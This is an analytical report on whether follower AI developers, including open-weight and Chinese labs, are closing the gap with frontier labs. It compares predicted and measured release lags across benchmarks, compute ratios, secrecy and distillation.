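Nobody knows how close pretraining is to its loss floor. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki lists the unknown floor as a problem for limits based on loss. OpenAI's loss began falling much faster in 2026, after a slow fall between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 that could easily have looked like the approach to a floor. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. A small further fall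 in loss brought a capability that earlier models had lacked, so a leader and a follower with nearly equal losses may still differ in important ways.

### How long convergence takes

Even a correct prediction of convergence may be of little practical use if the gap stays large for years. In the *Meek Models* calculation, the difference in loss takes 9.2 years from the start to fall to half its peak, or 25 years with the older exponent. In the projection for four-hour tasks, the gap peaks at about 47 points almost five years after GPT-4 and is still 8 points after ten years. METR's newer trend, with a doubling about every 3.5 months, would roughly halve those times.

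Secret methods delay convergence further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This shows that the company believes its secrets are valuable, but not how much compute they are worth.

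The loss formula can show what secrecy would do. Suppose that the richer developer still benefits from all algorithmic progress, while the poorer one never gets the secret part:

| Share of algorithmic progress that is public | Years until the gap peaks | Largest difference in loss | Years until the gap falls to half its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.3 | 0.20 | 9 |
| Half, in logarithms | 4.1 | 0.34 | 12 |
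| None | 5.8 | 0.55 | 22 |

The gap closes even in the last row, because the poorer developer still benefits from better hardware. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* also argues that any continuing shared progress eventually closes the gap. Assuming that the poorer developer never gets a method is also extreme, since followers usually get methods after a delay. Gains that grow with scale would have a similar effect to secrecy, because they make the richer developer's effective compute grow faster.

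A temporary lead can have permanent results. A company might use ten years of better performance to win most of the customers, or a government might use them to gain a military advantage. Neither would necessarily be undone if rivals' performance later caught up.

### Deciding whether a capability is bounded

Someone judging a particular case should work out what the user gains from better performance before choosing a test. For a patient who has an illness already known to medicine, diagnosis has a ceiling, because no model can do better than the correct answer. A ceiling is much less likely for a company searching for new treatments, because each success still leaves other diseases to work on. A general medical score would not distinguish between these two uses.

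Where a practical ceiling lies depends partly on how much harm mistakes do. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* notes that users need a higher success rate when they can't easily check the result or when failure is very harmful. A programmer with good automated tests may be nearly as happy with a model that succeeds 90% of the time as with one that succeeds 99%. The difference would matter much more to someone who lets the model move money without supervision, because the weaker model fails ten times as often.

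If scores have levelled off, a harder version of the test can help to find out why. Suppose two models both score 95% on short programming problems. If one still does much better on longer problems, the scores levelled off because the test was too easy, not because programming ability had reached a limit. If they also perform equally well on longer and less familiar problems, it is more plausible that both have reached a limit in ability, although they could have the same weakness.

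The developers' distance from the ceiling also matters. When the leader solves 30% of the tasks and the follower 10%, the gap will probably widen before it narrows, even though the score can't exceed 100%. At 98% and 92%, the gap has little room to widen. A long series of tasks, each with its own ceiling, can together behave like a capability without one. If customers move on to harder tasks whenever the old ones become routine, followers catch up on each task in turn while the leader stays ahead on the newest.

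Revenue can help check for a performance ceiling because it reflects what customers will pay for, not only what a test measures. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* calls it a singularly important measure for this reason. If revenue stops growing as developers add compute, larger training runs will eventually cost more than they earn, and the compute gap may shrink as well. Revenue can mislead, though, because a company may keep its customers through habit or high switching costs after it loses its performance advantage.

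Whether a capability has a ceiling affects what a government can expect from chip controls. If the capability is bounded in the terms that matter, controls can only delay a rival that still benefits from better hardware and algorithms. If it is unbounded, controls can preserve an advantage for as long as the difference in compute lasts.

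## Comparing the predictions with the measured lag

The lag is the easiest gap to check against evidence, because test scores and release dates are public, while outsiders can only guess at a company's effective compute. The explanations considered so far predict different things about it.

### What each explanation predicts

| If this happens | The lag should |
|---|---|
| Both developers share all progress and the compute ratio stays constant | Stay the same, or shorten if progress speeds up |
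| Techniques and capabilities spread faster than before | Shorten |
| The leader reaches a performance ceiling | Stay the same at first, then disappear |
| The leader adds chips faster, or new techniques keep favoring larger runs | Grow |
| The leader keeps its methods secret for longer | Grow by the extra delay |
| Each developer relies on its own research and nothing spreads | Be about two years at a compute ratio of 10, with a widening capability gap if AI speeds up research |

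The two years in the last row is how long the Follower's chips would take to grow tenfold if they multiplied by 3.3 a year, the growth rate Emberson estimates for the world's AI computing capacity.

As scores approach a ceiling, the difference between them shrinks long before the lag does. The lag is a difference between dates, so it is the same on any measure that rises with effective compute. Two models can score 98% and 99% on a test and still be a year apart. The lag shrinks only once the leader stops improving or the two models' scores become indistinguishable.

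### Measuring the lag from release dates

The simplest method measures the time between the day a developer published a model's weights and the earlier day when a publicly available proprietary model first had an equal or higher score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses this method with scores from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

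| Open-weight model | Developer | Year | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 2026 | 175 days |

Most of these flagship releases were two to six months behind the frontier, with no obvious trend. But the lag is smallest on release day and grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. K3.1 Pro's lag had reached 93 days by December 3. If followers released a model with a 64-day lag every four months, their average lag would be about 124 days.

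The lag also depends on the starting date. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot announced the model on October 24 and offered it through its own apps before publishing the weights. The lag was 53 days counting from October 24. The announcement date is better for comparing what two companies can build, and the date the weights were published is better for judging when anyone could run the model privately.

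Epoch AI averages the lag over days instead of releases. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model on its capabilities index and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. It rises to six months if the open-weight model must score higher, rather than close enough for the difference to be chance. The average gap in the same data was 8 index points, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year. Four months is therefore at the low end of what these data support.

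In September, Mozilla estimated a similar gap of about 4.4 months by fitting trends to METR's measurements of task length, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy.

### How the choice of test changes the answer

Estimates of the lag vary more between tests than between years. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4-Pro looked as good as models released only two months earlier.

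CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included two that are not public. V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics contest, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI belongs to the US government, which has a stake in the answer, but its estimate agrees with Epoch AI's index, where V4-Pro scored 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150.0.

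Kimi K3's lag also varies by benchmark. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated a lag of 1.2–1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but 4.4–5.3 months from a preliminary score on Epoch AI's index. Agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. On FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, K3 scored lower than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

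The gap was also wide in hacking. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% in a government study, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. The gap can be wider on longer tasks. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on narrow cyber tasks and seven months behind on long simulated attacks. Wide gaps also occur outside cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

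SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for some of this variation. It divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and uses different benchmarks for each. In its account, a leading company starts each era with an advance that puts it ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. The time open-weight models took to match the closed model that started each era halved from one era to the next.

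Three eras are too few to establish a trend. Followers could also take less time to match the model that started each era without getting any closer to the leader's latest model. But the cycle would explain why followers can score about as well as the leader on an established benchmark and far worse on a new one.

### The compute ratio that the lag implies

Running the lag formula backwards turns a lag into a ratio of effective compute. If effective compute grows by a factor of g a year, a developer that is T years ahead has

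g^T

times as much as its follower. At tenfold annual growth, K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days gives 10^(93/365), or about 1.8.

| Lag | Ratio at threefold growth | Ratio at tenfold growth | Ratio at thirtyfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 days | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 8 months | 2.1 | 4.6 | 9.7 |

Growth here includes the effect of larger training runs. The last column would apply if, for example, better methods contributed a factor of ten and extra chips contributed a factor of three.

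The real difference in compute seems to be much larger than a factor of 1.8. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25, or 11 times as much, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. These models are older than K3.1 Pro and the Claude model it matched, but Epoch AI also puts the general gap between frontier companies and those short of compute at roughly a factor of ten. Fortune (2026) reports that Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company "didn’t have the luxury to simply scale up compute".

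Shared progress alone can't reconcile a ratio of 10 with a lag of 93 days, because effective compute would have to grow about 8,400-fold a year. The K2.5 figures lead to a similar problem. K2.5 came within two index points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. To match GPT-5 fully in that time with an eleventh of the compute, Moonshot would have needed efficiency to improve about 170-fold a year, near the top of Scher's range for catch-up progress.

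### What could fill the gap

If the true compute ratio is about 10 and the effective ratio is 1.8, followers are using their compute five to six times as efficiently as leaders. Copying the leader's methods can't explain this, because a follower that copied every method would be only as efficient as the leader.

Followers may have developed better methods of their own, which could explain the difference between the predicted and measured lag, but Epoch AI doubts that they innovate faster. Companies with plenty of compute produced many of the most notable advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models. They can also afford more researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for local prices.

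Distillation is more promising, because the follower's compute total leaves out the compute the leader used for the teacher model. Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold gap several-fold but doesn't close it. One of its few pieces of evidence is that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of Olmo 3's training process, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's effect.

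The student model also has to be large enough. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on a graduate-level science test and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%, compared with 72% for R1.

The measured lag may also be too short. Suppose that distillation is worth a factor of three and that the leader is three months further ahead than its public models suggest, which makes the true lag about six months. At tenfold annual growth, a six-month lag gives an effective ratio of 3.2. Multiplying by three for distillation gives 9.6, close to the ratio of 10, without assuming that the follower does better research.

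On harder tests, the measured lag may be no shorter than the followers' compute would predict. The eight-month lag that CAISI measured corresponds to a leader-to-follower ratio of 9.7 in effective compute, if effective compute grows thirtyfold a year. Whether followers are doing surprisingly well for their compute therefore depends on the test and on the growth rate of effective compute, which nobody knows well.

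### Why the measured lag can mislead

Release dates don't show when a company first had a capability. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. When Amazon released Ergo on December 1, Claude Fable 5, the model it matched, had been public for 175 days. If the February version of Mythos was about as good as Fable 5, Anthropic had been at that level for 280 days. But followers also finish their models before releasing them, so only the difference between the two delays should be added to the measured lag. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States adds about a month to that difference.

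Companies can also tune their models to popular benchmarks, which would explain part of the difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates for V4-Pro. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because the developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for the public ones. It therefore warns that its four-month estimate may be too low.

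Another problem is that open-weight developers aren't always short of compute. Llama 3.1 405B used about 11 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3, and more than Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. Llama's 71-day lag is therefore no evidence of what a developer with few chips can do. Amazon is one of the world's largest buyers of computing equipment, yet Ergo had the longest lag in Raschka's table. A company's lag depends on its methods, its staff and the share of its chips it gives to a project, as well as on its total stock of chips.

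This may be one reason why Chinese models have been further behind than open-weight models as a group. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 onwards, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Its average lag for open-weight models was about three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The open-weight group includes Meta's models, which were among the best in that group for much of the period.

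Without Meta and Amazon, the lags in Raschka's table fall from 130 days to 95 and then 64. These three releases by two companies are weak evidence of convergence.

A follower that distills a capability from the leader's models has that capability, so the measured lag is correct. But the lag then depends on the leader continuing to sell access to those models, and it might lengthen if the leader stopped, even if neither company's compute changed.

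### What the record rules out

The evidence is strongest against complete isolation, in which each developer has to make every discovery itself. A tenfold compute disadvantage would then mean a lag of about two years. The recent estimates are all under one year, and even the longest gap between Chinese and American models since 2023 was 14 months. Followers must be getting much of the benefit of leaders' discoveries fairly quickly, although having more chips may well produce more discoveries.

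The hypothesis that algorithmic progress is shared and nothing else affects the lag is harder to reject. With a compute ratio of 10 and tenfold annual growth, it predicts a lag of one year. The lags of three or four months on general indexes contradict this prediction, but the eight-month lag on CAISI's tests would fit if growth were somewhat faster.

Followers have not fully caught up, and forecasts of whether they will do so depend on which capability index is used. scaling01 extrapolated the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027. On Epoch AI's index, the two trend lines never cross. The Artificial Analysis index has a maximum of 100, so its scores will tend to converge even if the models' capabilities do not.

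The lag between some developers has shortened from 130 days to 64, but the record can't show why. Faster copying or better tuning to benchmarks could have caused the drop. Faster shared progress would also shorten the lag, even if the ratio of effective compute stayed constant.

A leader's advantage in effective compute can grow while the lag stays steady, because each month of lag represents a larger gap when progress is faster. The average lag Epoch AI measured for open-weight models rose slightly, from three months to four, over a period in which progress probably sped up. The leaders' advantage may therefore have increased, but the lag alone can't show whether extra chips, secret methods or scale-dependent techniques were responsible.

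Past lags are also a poor guide to how long followers will take to match today's best model. In July, scaling01 projected from Epoch AI's index that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. On the index that Raschka uses, K3.1 Pro had already passed Fable 5 by November. If Fable 5 is about as good as Mythos Preview, the lag was only seven months. The two indexes weight skills differently, so the projection could still prove right on Epoch AI's index. Finding out whether followers are catching up more generally would require evaluators to give both models the same private tests, including long tasks, and developers to disclose how much compute they used.
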